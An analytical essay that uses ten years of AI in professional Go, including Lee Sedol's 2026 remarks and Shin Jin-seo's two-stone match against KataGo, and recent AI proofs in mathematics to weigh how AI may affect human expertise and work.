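"I faced the issues of AI early, but it will happen for others," Lee told families at the Seoul education fair in 2024. He is right only if AI overtakes people at other kinds of work as it overtook Go players, and those people then feel the effects much as he did. Ten years of professional Go provide decent evidence about the effects, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will overtake an accountant or a nurse.

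In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) argues that AlphaGo's methods carry over to other fields. He writes that its move 37 signalled that researchers had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. His company has an interest in tracing today's AI back to its most famous match. Even if he is right about the methods, that would not show what will happen to the people who do the work.

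### What happened to professional Go

Professional Go players now build their training around AI. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), competing without it is essentially impossible, and players try to copy its moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, starts each morning with KataGo, an openly available program stronger than any human, and studies the blue spot that marks its suggested move. Jang reports that players used to rest or look over old games the day before a match, but now practise against AI until shortly before it starts.

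The work around the game changed too. Xu's *These Seven Years We've Been Living With AI*, a 2023 Chinese report, describes players who no longer gather to review important games and instead check the program's win rates on their phones. Gu Li, the champion who called Lee's move 78 divine, told Xu that he used to make bold predictions as a commentator but now defers to the "AI teacher". By 2023, Golaxy, a Chinese supplier of Go software, had nearly 200,000 paying users.

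Human play in Go improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by how close its chance of winning came to that of a strong program's preferred move, using the program's own estimates. The quality of moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes AI's wins as a chance for players to rethink their moves.

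The study can't settle whether AI turned Go from an art into an answer sheet, as Lee complains, though its results seem to count against him. It treats a move as new the first time a professional plays it, even if the player learned it from a program. The quality score also comes from a program, so players who imitate programs will tend to score well. The games stop in 2021, before most of the period in which Lee says players began to find a human style again.

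A later measure is how often a player chooses the same move as the program. Shin does so over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned commentary, puts the professional average at 28.5% and traces both figures to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League. So even the player best known for resembling AI departs from its first choice about six times in ten. The figure doesn't distinguish departures that are mistakes or equally good alternatives from real invention. Shin thinks there is still something to invent, and he describes true study with AI as "aiming for an answer beyond the answer" in a passage from his autobiography quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*.

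Professional Go has survived, at least at the top. The winner of the LG Cup, a major international tournament, received 300 million won in June 2026 and the runner-up 100 million, according to Star News Korea (2026). But we can't infer much about ordinary professionals' income from one tournament. Reliable totals for prize money and enrolment in Go schools since 2016 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the profession as a whole has grown or shrunk. Even a clear fall in enrolment would be hard to attribute to AI, because South Korea has fewer children than it had ten years ago.

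### Lee's "gap society"

On 16 July 2026, Lee lectured to chief executives at a Federation of Korean Industries summer forum on the island of Jeju. He told them he had expected AI programs to raise the level of all Go players and end the dominance of absolute champions. "The opposite happened," Jo quotes him as saying. He said it had become almost impossible for lower-ranked players to beat the top ones, who used and understood AI better.

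Lee expects something similar outside Go, a "gap society" in which differences between people widen faster and faster. He distinguished people who only ask AI questions from those who use it as an agent. According to Jo, he said the gap between these groups will become as wide as the one between people who can and can't read. Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *AI's future hinges on smarter users, better chips, new business models*, reports that Lee Sedol expected it to be even wider than that.

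He also worried about people who use AI without understanding it. AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version, had amazed him. When AlphaGo Zero followed some months later, he couldn't even be amazed, because he no longer understood what its moves were for. He suspected people in other industries were in the same position.

Lee advised people to keep their convictions and philosophy but let go of preconceptions, and to combine knowledge from different fields. He thought AI comes up with creative ideas because it has "no fixed mindset". But he said conviction, philosophy and narrative are things "only humans have", and that people who are clear about all three can get through any era. Seoul Shinmun's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) summarises his view that people set the direction and AI is overwhelmingly capable within a limited area.

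His claim about Go is plausible, but the press reports contain no figures for it. Go also had dominant champions before AI, including Lee Changho and Lee Sedol himself. Today's top players can still be beaten. A month before the lecture, Wang Xinghao, who ranks fourth in China, beat Shin in the LG Cup semifinal and went on to win the tournament, Star News Korea reports. This doesn't refute Lee, because Wang is a top player too. A proper test would compare how often players outside the top 50 beat players in the top ten before and after 2016. There is also some evidence that AI has made competition more equal. Fanatical Futurist reports that more women are climbing the ranks because AI has given more people access to good training.

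The claim is harder to extend to society. Tournament players can't consult AI during a game, so it helps them only through what they have learned from it. If the rules allowed it, a club player could copy KataGo's moves from a phone and beat Shin. Office workers can keep AI open all day, and a weak worker may gain more than a strong one by handing in the AI's answer. The gap Lee describes could still appear where AI needs skilled direction, which seems to be why he singled out agents. But his demonstration in March, when five agents built an application from a conversation with him, suggests that directing them may soon take little skill.

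Conviction, philosophy and narrative are harder to test. A chatbot can draft a company's philosophy and founding story in seconds, but it can't stake a career on them, and perhaps that is what Lee meant by conviction. That kind of conviction suits an audience of chief executives, who choose a direction and answer for the result, but a young applicant who has it still needs someone to hire her. It is also hard to tell a conviction from a preconception in advance. In February 2016, for example, Lee was sure he would beat AlphaGo, but he lost the match the next month.

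Two months after Jeju, at a Seoul conference on 9 September, Lee described the difference in strength between himself and Shin as "heaven and earth". According to Jang, he said he would now need handicap stones against Shin and attributed this to AI's enormous progress. AI can't be the whole explanation, since Lee is 43 and has been out of competition for nearly seven years. Lee still drew a hopeful lesson, saying Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly the more they understand and study AI. His fellow speaker Kim Deok-jin, who heads an IT research institute, added that the players who kept puzzling over AI's moves were the ones who got ahead. Neither man's point implies that people are catching up with AI, a possibility Shin had tested in July.

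### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The day after Lee's Jeju lecture, Shin began a three-game match against KataGo in a television studio in Seoul.

| Date | Handicap | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Two stones | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July 2026 | Two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299 (reports differ) |
| 21 July 2026 | Two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

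KataGo's unexpected early moves unsettled Shin in the first game, and he never recovered. *이세돌 이후 10년* (Lee Bok-jin, 2026) reported the loss as another human failure to get past the same barrier. For the second game, Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The opening worked, but he came under such pressure in the middle of the game that he thought he was losing, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). He held on and won after four hours and 50 minutes, in what *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다* (Cheon, 2026) called a bloody struggle.

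The third game was calmer. Shin avoided fights and built territory along the top and in the centre, and his estimated chance of winning stayed at or above 99% throughout, according to Ilgan Sports' *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승* (2026). He earned 250 million won and a car from the match.

In all three games, Shin played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo moved. In an even game Black has one stone down at that point, so the handicap amounts to one extra move. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, calls it "only a slight advantage", but it is large when counted in points. Yangcheng Evening News valued it at about 17 points, and Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives Shin an 18.5-point lead at the start of the final game.

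The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours per game and then 30-second overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, so it would probably have been harder to beat on a more powerful machine.

If the figure of 18.5 points is right, KataGo won back 14 of those points in the second game and seven in the third. These numbers depend on the final margin, which is a poor measure of the gap in skill between the best human and the program, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple. Three games is also a small sample. If Shin's real chance of winning each game were only one in four, he would win at least two of the three about 16% of the time.

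The result was still a surprise. Guancha, drawing on Korean coverage, reports that KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly at two stones, and that most people in Korean Go thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. According to Ilgan Sports, he is the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo with that handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap, but Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is impossible at this point.

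When Lee retired, he called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". That still holds for ordinary even games between a professional and a top program, but it was never true without exception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to exploit blind spots in the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. Shin showed, without exploiting such blind spots, that the gap is small enough for the best human to compete on favourable terms. He also showed that another way of playing suited him better than imitating AI, and said afterwards that copying its moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses.

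Handicaps let Go players of very different strengths have a good game, but an employer has no reason to give the slower worker a head start.

### How Go differs from most work

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which is why programs could learn it so well. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself and learned from every result. Lawyers can't repeat a divorce with different advice to see which works best. On this view, programs mastered Go early because it was unusually easy to practise, and people in other fields may not experience what Lee did for a long time.

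But a Go program can only play Go, while generative AI has learned from writing about nearly every occupation, so it can improve at many of them at once. The lack of a score can also hurt the human. If Shin beats KataGo, nobody can dispute the result. A translator who believes her version is better than the machine's has to convince a client who can't read the original, and the client may settle for the cheaper one even if she is right.

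Fans and sponsors pay to see people play, so AI has not taken any professional's place in the LG Cup. Most employers pay for the output and care less about who produced it. In that respect, Go probably understates the harm AI could do elsewhere. Lee still had his job when he lost his sense of purpose, but many other people could lose their jobs. Some work is more like Go because the customer wants a person, including live performance and perhaps teaching small children. Even in Go, the demand for people protects players better than it protects others who work in the game, such as commentators. Gu Li found this when he had to defer to a program in his commentary.

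In another way, Go makes the future look too harsh. Every game has a loser, so players can't all win more games by improving. But in medicine, AI can help one hospital treat its patients better without making treatment worse at another. Cheaper treatment could also lead to more of it, and so more work for staff.

Go players also learned how they compared with AI within about a week, during a match watched around the world. Most jobs consist of many tasks, which AI is likely to take over one at a time. That gives people longer to adapt, but there may be no single event that makes them realize they need to start.

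### Mathematics as a second case

Mathematics is a useful comparison because AI has recently been used on its most famous problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Twelve days later Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant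 subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Mathematicians had objected before either proof appeared. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

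This is close to what Lee says about Go. In both cases the experts agree that the machine gets the right answers, but say that the answers were never the only thing that mattered. Lee valued the search and the game that two people make together, while the medallists value what mathematicians come to understand along the way. Both complaints come from people at the very top of their field, who have the most to lose when a machine takes first place, and less famous colleagues may see things differently.

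KataGo's moves come without reasons, but a proof consists of reasons, so in principle people can study it and learn why the result is true. How practical that is depends on the proof. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but no one could read it all. A version posted five days after the first had 76,000 lines, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The invariant subspace paper is five pages long. Mathematicians may come to understand a proof some time after it appears, which would give them plenty to do, though it would be a different job from the one many of them trained for.

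Mathematicians can also choose new questions and define new objects, while Go professionals must play by fixed rules. A theorem is useful to others whether a person or an AI proves it. But mathematics has no equivalent of the tournament rules that keep AI out of Go matches. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Universities and funders also don't pay to watch mathematicians work, as fans do with Go players. They can increasingly get theorems from AI, but they still need mathematicians if they want people who understand the theorems and can teach them.

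Mathematics therefore supports Lee's prediction, because a second group of experts has met the same problem about ten years after he did. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs. A computer can check a proof much as it can count the points at the end of a Go game, which is part of why AI has advanced so far in both. Most work has no such check, so a profession like law or teaching would be a better test of whether Lee's experience is general.
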